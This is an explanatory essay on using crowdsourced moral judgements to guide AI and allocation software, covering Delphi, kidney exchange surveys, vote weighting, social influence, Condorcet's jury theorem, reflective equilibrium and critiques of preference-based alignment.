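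Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented Delphi, the best-known system of this kind, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements from several datasets, including ETHICS. Small changes in context could change Delphi's answers. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It matched 92.8% of the crowd's labels on new examples, compared with 60.2% for the language model GPT-3. Its public demonstration received over four million queries.

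Critics soon found that Delphi gave strange answers. An early version called it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children, according to a critique from the Carnegie Council. Talat and colleagues found problems in the data, which included advice not to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy as a moral judgement. Delphi's developers had also treated the majority view of three annotators as correct. If 70% of people agree on a judgement, a panel of three will return the minority view 22% of the time.

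Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging judgements. They recall a contest described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the truth. That worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma people, and a model trained on those people's judgements could learn the prejudice. They also argue that moral views develop through debate and dissent, which a model leaves out if it only returns a verdict.

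The argument is more persuasive against using Delphi as a judge than against using it to describe opinion. In a later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat and colleagues allow that such a model might at best reproduce the spread of judgements among the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. But Delphi gave one verdict per query, so users couldn't see that spread.

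Delphi's developers replied that they were describing people's judgements, not laying down moral truths. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), they say that the judgements came mainly from educated, white American crowdworkers, and that publishing them does not mean endorsing them. They present Delphi as half of the philosopher John Rawls's proposed method of finding patterns in many people's judgements and then correcting those patterns using principles of justice.

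The researchers also tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups such as poor and homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world. Adding training examples about social justice reduced the two figures to 0.7% and 0.1%.

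With this test, Jiang and colleagues in effect conceded an important part of the criticism. They took the Declaration as the standard and counted any departure from it as bias, instead of polling crowdworkers on whether homeless people have rights and treating the majority's answer as correct.

### Datasets that keep the disagreement

Ghafouri and colleagues report that chatbot developers still typically use the majority's judgement to train the model that predicts people's ratings, and remove or give less weight to items on which people disagree. This makes the labels more reliable, but gives the chatbot the least guidance on the questions where people's values differ most.

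Newer datasets such as PRISM and PluriHarms keep each person's ratings. Researchers can use them to train a model that predicts the whole spread of answers, or one that adapts to an individual. With either approach, someone still has to decide what a chatbot should do when people disagree, but they can see the disagreement when they decide.

Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, looked for divisive cases. They collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the poster is at fault. In 105 of the disputes, the minority view received between 30% and 50% of the verdicts. The dataset records how the verdicts divided and how certain the comments on each side sounded.

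Estimating how people's judgements are distributed requires many more answers than choosing a majority label. If 70% of people hold a view, the closest estimates that five answers can give are 60% and 80%. With 50 answers, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and with 400 it is between 4 and 5.

### Whose judgements count

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. The Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers, the kidney exchange scores came from workers on Mechanical Turk, and Delphi's training judgements came mostly from Americans. Delphi wrongly classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean, and adding more American annotators would not have corrected the error.

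Even with a worldwide sample, someone has to decide what counts as one vote. Noothigattu and colleagues gave every visitor the same weight, so a country with more visitors had more influence. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats each country as one voter instead. Here is an imaginary case in which the two approaches disagree:

| | Visitors | Share who choose outcome A |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 800,000 | 70% |
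| Country 2 | 100,000 | 30% |
| Country 3 | 100,000 | 30% |

Outcome A gets 62% of the visitors' votes but loses in two of the three countries. It wins if every visitor counts equally, but only because the website is so popular in Country 1. Counting every country equally instead gives each visitor from the smaller countries eight times as much influence as a visitor from Country 1. Weighting each country by its population would remove the effect of the website's popularity, but the people who chose to take part might still differ from others in their country.

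Another approach is to ask the people the decision affects. Some of the researchers behind the voting-based system worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Their voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and had a reason to answer carefully. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted about 90% of their answers.

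Freedman and colleagues also say that a real kidney exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons in setting its weights, and they don't recommend using the ones from their own survey. They admit that the right mix of people isn't obvious. For example, doctors know more than the public about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, but medical training doesn't seem to help much in judging how much a patient's children should count.

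The people affected can also disagree along group lines, as white and ethnic minority patients did over tissue matching in Clark and colleagues' British survey. Giving every patient an equal vote would let the larger group set a rule that mainly disadvantages the smaller one. A health service could give the groups equal weight or limit how much any group can lose, but it would have to justify that choice on grounds other than the vote.

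### When people can see how others voted

Combining people's judgements could produce better ones as well as settle disagreements. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues have suggested that a system built from many people's moral views might be morally better than any one of those people, because individual mistakes would cancel out. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out. Both ideas depend on people making different mistakes, because a mistake that people copy from one another can appear thousands of times and would not cancel out.

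Chen and colleagues tested how easily people change their moral judgements when they learn about other people's. Each of the 2,159 participants judged whether the person posting was at fault in two of the Reddit disputes and said how confident they were. Some then learned how the Reddit verdicts divided, how certain each side was, or both, but saw no arguments. A control group did an unrelated task instead. Everyone then gave their verdict and confidence again.

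| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Became more confident, among those who could |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among participants who saw only how the verdicts divided, 27.3% of those in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. These figures include small losses of confidence as well as reversals, so the share who changed their verdict may be much smaller.

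Even so, this kind of influence can exaggerate a majority. Suppose a group is split 60 to 40, and half of the people who waver in each camp change sides. The minority loses about 5.5 percentage points and gains about 2.4, so the split becomes roughly 63 to 37. If new arrivals see this larger majority, it may grow again even though nobody has offered a new argument.

Influence also makes a large vote less informative than it looks. If the votes of any two people have a correlation of ρ because of a shared influence, then n votes are worth about as much as

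n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 votes and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about 10. The formula shows how precisely the votes reveal what people would have said without the shared influence. A poll that reports a tiny margin of error based on 1,000 votes would therefore be far too confident.

On the Reddit forum that supplied the disputes, Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of up and down votes, partly because those votes tend to follow the majority. But the comments aren't fully independent either, because users can read earlier ones before they give a verdict.

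People who answer a survey alone are less exposed to this sort of pressure, though they may bring opinions from the same forums and news sites. Responding to other people's views isn't always a mistake, since someone who finds that most people disagree with them has a reason to think again. The experiment can't show whether the revised judgements were better or worse, and it measured only immediate reactions, which may not last.

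Researchers can collect people's own verdicts before showing them anyone else's, as Chen and colleagues did, then ask again and keep both answers. The first answers would be better for counting separate opinions. The second would be more useful if people had also seen the reasons behind the other verdicts, since an argument could then have changed their minds, rather than just the number of people who disagreed with them.

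## Whether people's judgements can settle what is right

Even if a perfect survey showed how much weight people give to a patient's past crimes when allocating kidneys, a designer of allocation software would still have to decide whether to use that weight. In a perfect survey, everyone in the country would answer sincerely, understand the question in the same way, and give the same answers next month or with a real patient waiting. To use invented numbers, it might show that people take 0.5 points off a patient's score for each serious crime and add 0.1 for each life-year gained. A patient with two serious crimes would then need to gain ten more years than an otherwise identical patient with none to get the same score.

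Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) report in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that most kidney exchanges choose recipients by medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time, but that many people in their team's surveys also want transplant centres to consider a record of violent crime. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed agreed, because they thought irresponsible conduct should lower a patient's priority. Others objected that crimes have no medical relevance, that it is unfair to hold someone's past against them, or that counting crimes would add to existing biases in society.

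People disagree about what even a perfect survey of moral judgements could establish. Some think it would only describe opinion, while others think it would be fallible evidence of what is right. Some think its results would have authority because the people affected should have a say. Others see the results as a starting point for people to correct through reflection.

### A record of opinion

A survey can show that people give criminal records a weight of −0.5, but not that they should. Someone might think this because they believe that moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, or that there is no moral truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* discusses a related objection, which the philosopher Richard Brandt raised in 1979. He saw no reason to think that the moral beliefs people hold most firmly are the most credible. A person's beliefs could fit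 together perfectly and still be false.

A designer who takes this view can use the weight to predict the complaints a hospital would get if it ignored criminal records, but not as a reason for or against ignoring them.

But leaving the weight out is also a moral decision, because it sets the weight at zero, which is what people who think crimes are irrelevant want. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to justify them by appealing to human judgement in some way. If that is right, a designer who sets aside the public's judgement has to rely on another judgement, quite possibly their own. This doesn't show that the judgement should come from a survey, since a philosopher's careful argument also appeals to human judgement.

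### Fallible evidence and Condorcet's theorem

Another approach is to treat respondents' judgements as evidence of what is right. If there is a right answer about whether crimes should count, and each person has some ability to recognise it, many people's judgements together might be more reliable than one person's.

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his theorem, which applies to a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

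People's errors are not independent when they have a common source. A secret ballot keeps voters from copying one another, but they may still have seen the same evidence and absorbed the same assumptions.

Suppose the shared influences are helpful on 75% of questions, and each person then has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 25%, the influences are misleading and that chance falls to 30%. Each person is right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). The table compares majorities of these people with majorities of people who are also right 60% of the time but make independent errors.

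| Number of voters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared influences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 75% |

When people share influences, the majority in a large group is almost always right if those influences help and almost always wrong if they mislead. Its accuracy therefore can't rise above 75%, the share of questions on which the influences help. On the misleading questions, adding voters makes the result worse. One person has a 30% chance of being right, but a majority of 101 people has almost no chance. About 70% of people agree in both cases, so the size of the majority doesn't show whether it is right.

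Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors and the members of many expert panels depend on a shared body of evidence. So do respondents to the kidney survey. They read that a patient has committed two serious crimes, but not how long ago or whether the patient has since reformed, and surveying more people would not supply those facts.

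The theorem's other assumptions are also hard to check for moral questions. In their chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems is that an objectively correct option exists. This assumption doesn't require moral facts to exist independently of people. According to the separate Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same title, a standard constructed by a society would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote.

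Voters also have to be right more often than wrong. If each had only a 40% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority of 101 voters would be wrong 98% of the time. Nobody has an independent list of correct answers to moral questions, so researchers can judge people's competence only against moral judgements they already trust.

A designer who accepts the survey as evidence should therefore take it as some reason to think crimes should count. The theorem concerns that yes-or-no question, so it does not support −0.5 over −0.1. The designer could get better evidence by asking people whose errors are likely to differ, such as victims of crime, former prisoners, surgeons, and people in countries with different justice systems. Agreement among these groups would be much more convincing than another hundred thousand answers from the same kind of respondent.

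### A right to have a say

People's judgements could also have authority without being accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view that excluding people from a democratic decision is unfair even if they are incompetent beyond reasonable doubt. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may be more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify the more competent people beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone excluded could rightfully object to being ruled by the rest. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that because the public pays for public hospitals, it has some right to have its values represented.

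Respondents who know little about transplants give weaker evidence of what is right, but they still have a claim to be heard. Predicting their answers, even perfectly, doesn't satisfy that claim, because it doesn't give them a vote. Respondents who were paid to choose between imaginary patients may not have taken part in the decision either, if they didn't know that their answers would set a policy.

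If a fair public process adopted the weight of −0.5, a designer who held this view would have a strong reason to use it, even while thinking it mistaken. But patients with criminal records are also entitled to a say, and they have the most to lose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that when people disagree about what is harmful, those most directly affected could decide, or the person who objects most strongly could get all the weight. In kidney allocation, either rule might reduce or remove the penalty for crimes. However, a patient who loses a kidney to someone with a violent past is also directly affected, and may object just as strongly.

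Most supporters of majority rule also accept limits on what a majority may do to a minority. They could agree that the public should have a say in kidney allocation and still disagree about whether the public may penalise patients for crimes they have already been punished for.

### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed starting with people's judgements and then revising them. He began with considered judgements, which people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. For example, they should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the answer. He also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly.

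The next step is to look for principles that would explain these judgements and to adjust both until they agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

Suppose a respondent is confident that two violent crimes should lower a patient's priority. She might justify this with the principle that people who seriously harm others lose part of their claim to public help. But the same principle would put them at the back of the queue in an emergency ward, which she finds appalling. She could accept that result, limit the principle to very scarce treatments, or give up her original judgement. If she instead adopts the principle that only need and medical benefit should count, she can no longer favour patients with children, though she wants to. She keeps revising until her principles and judgements fit together.

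If she only made her initial judgements consistent, she would reach what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. He favoured a wide one, which also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from philosophy and science. To reach it, the respondent would have to consider evidence about wrongful convictions and unequal policing, and theories of what punishment is for. For instance, if an offender who has served a prison sentence has been fully punished, losing a kidney as well looks like a second punishment.

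She might end with a weight of −0.5, with zero, or with a rule that applies only to certain crimes. A designer can't learn which from the survey, because it records the judgements she had before she started reflecting.

Critics of this method argue that discarding hesitant judgements could remove the ones that would have corrected a person's other views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels, without much confidence, that equality matters. A researcher who drops respondents' least confident answers in a kidney study runs the same risk.

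Two careful people can also reach different equilibria. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that they can trace where they diverged and ask whether either went wrong. If neither did, he thinks both views may be equally justified. That is a reasonable position in moral theory, but a designer would still have to choose between two equally justified weights for the software.

Reflection may also fail to remove biases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of moral dilemmas affected the judgements of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of the method answer that wide reflection includes knowing about such effects, so a careful thinker can compensate for them. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people do this well.

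Rawls described a method for individuals to work out their own views, but others have adapted it to use evidence from the public. In 2021, Julian Savulescu and colleagues described a version that uses survey data. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit revised their theory of disadvantage in response to interviews with disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them.

Alice Baderin proposes that philosophers use the public's judgements about particular cases but do the theorising themselves. She argues that judgements can test a principle only if they are independent of it, and philosophers' own judgements hardly ever are. Kidney comparisons supply judgements about cases, so they suit this approach. A designer who followed Baderin could reject the weight of −0.5 if there were a good argument against it. But if the designer never changed a principle in response to the public's judgements,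 the survey would serve no purpose.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked with Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer on the kidney studies, has proposed using AI to make some of these corrections. He and Skorburg begin with a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

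Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would ask people which features matter and train a model on their judgements, much as Freedman and colleagues did for kidney exchanges. They would then predict what people would judge if informed, rational and impartial.

This last step comes from ideal observer theory, which holds, roughly, that we are justified in believing an act is wrong if and only if an observer with these qualities would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only the weaker claim that such disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong. As a precedent, they cite the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They cite a 1976 study as confirming this.

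Whoever decides which judgements are biased could impose their own values on everyone else. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that most people already accept that ignorance, confusion, excessive emotion and bias shouldn't determine moral judgements, since they criticise their opponents for these faults. They argue that correcting for these faults would therefore help people apply their own standards. When two sides accuse each other of bias, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would predict what each side would think without these distortions.

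This reply works well when people agree that a factor shouldn't count. Almost all of the participants Keswani and colleagues interviewed said without prompting that attributes such as race, gender, religion and sexual orientation were irrelevant. If a model showed that the same people gave Black patients lower scores, a designer who removed the weight on race would be applying a standard those people had stated themselves.

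Ignorance is also fairly easy to deal with. Suppose some respondents penalise patients for past crimes only because they expect former offenders to neglect a new kidney. Researchers can show them evidence about whether that is true and ask again. The average weight on crimes might then change from −0.5 to −0.3.

The remaining −0.3 comes from people who think that someone who has hurt others is less deserving of a kidney. They agree that bias is wrong but deny that their view is biased, while their opponents call it prejudice. To predict what these people would think if they were impartial, a modeller first has to decide whether an impartial person could consider what people deserve. The two sides disagree about that question, so the prediction can't settle it. The method is useful for correcting mistakes that people would acknowledge, but it can't resolve a disagreement about values.

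A model trained on ordinary answers has few or no examples of how informed and impartial people judge, so nobody can check its predictions of those judgements. Where possible, it would be safer to give people the missing facts and ask them again than to predict what they would say.

### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences at all, however accurately researchers measure them.

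One of their reasons is that a preference records which option someone favours, but not why. The weight of −0.5 could reflect a forecast about who will look after a kidney, a belief about who deserves one, or both. These reasons can lead to different choices in a new case, such as a patient who committed a terrible crime 40 years ago and has lived responsibly since. The weight alone doesn't show how people would want it applied to that patient.

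A person may also have no ranking of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. A utility function has to rank the two options or treat them as equal, so it can't represent this person's view.

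Their third reason is that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. Finally, the preferences researchers collect may not be the ones that matter. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but they might still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't reproduce them.

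Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people with a stake in it have agreed on through negotiation. They think chatbot training already works partly like this. Annotators usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they personally prefer, and the model learns an approximation of those standards from their choices.

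They also propose modelling human decisions in three stages: evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against one another where possible, and then choose. The kidney interviewees appealed to several values, including benefit, urgency, the number of people helped, responsibility and fairness. If a model kept these apart, a committee could remove the penalty for past wrongdoing but keep a forecast of how well a patient would care for the kidney. A single weight on crimes would combine the two, so the committee would have to keep or drop both.

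The strongest answer to this critique is that any alternative also needs evidence from people, because someone has to find out what the right standards are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They would train AI assistants on people's judgements of what good assistance is, and concede that even formal theories of moral reasoning must ultimately be tested against human judgement.

Kanwal and colleagues move further away from imitating human judgements, which they warn could reproduce the limits of human reasoning. They would prefer systems whose moral reasoning improves as their computing resources grow. But they define improvement relative to a fixed moral objective and take no position on what it should be, and choosing one would again require human judgement.

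People can misunderstand a question about standards, waver over it or respond to its wording, as they can with a question about two patients. The critique is therefore a good reason to ask different questions and to stop treating satisfied preferences as the goal, but researchers would still face the problems of measuring what people think.

### Asking for reasons

A researcher can ask people whether criminal records should count, and why, instead of inferring a weight from their choices. Their reasons would help separate a prediction about how well a patient would care for a kidney from a belief about what the patient deserves. Explaining their reasons can also change people's minds, as it did for four of the kidney interviewees.

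Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to surveys and holding citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue and try to reach a consensus. They have not tested an assembly on kidney allocation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two methods for chatbots. In moral graph elicitation, people describe the values behind their answers and judge which of those values are wiser. In collective constitutional AI, members of the public help write the principles that guide a chatbot's training.

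The four interviewees' later views were not necessarily better than their earlier ones. Researchers could look for improvement, even without knowing the right answer, by randomly assigning people either to discuss a question or to answer it alone. If discussion helps, those who took part should be more likely to stand by their answers months later, and less likely to change them when the question is reworded.

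Discussion also affects how strongly a majority's agreement counts as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who deliberate share their sources, so each person judges from a wider range of sources but the group becomes less diverse. If 100 members of an assembly agree that crimes should count, they may be better informed than 100 survey respondents, but their judgements are no longer independent. A designer may instead think the assembly has authority because those affected should have a say. That designer needs to know whether it included patients with criminal records.
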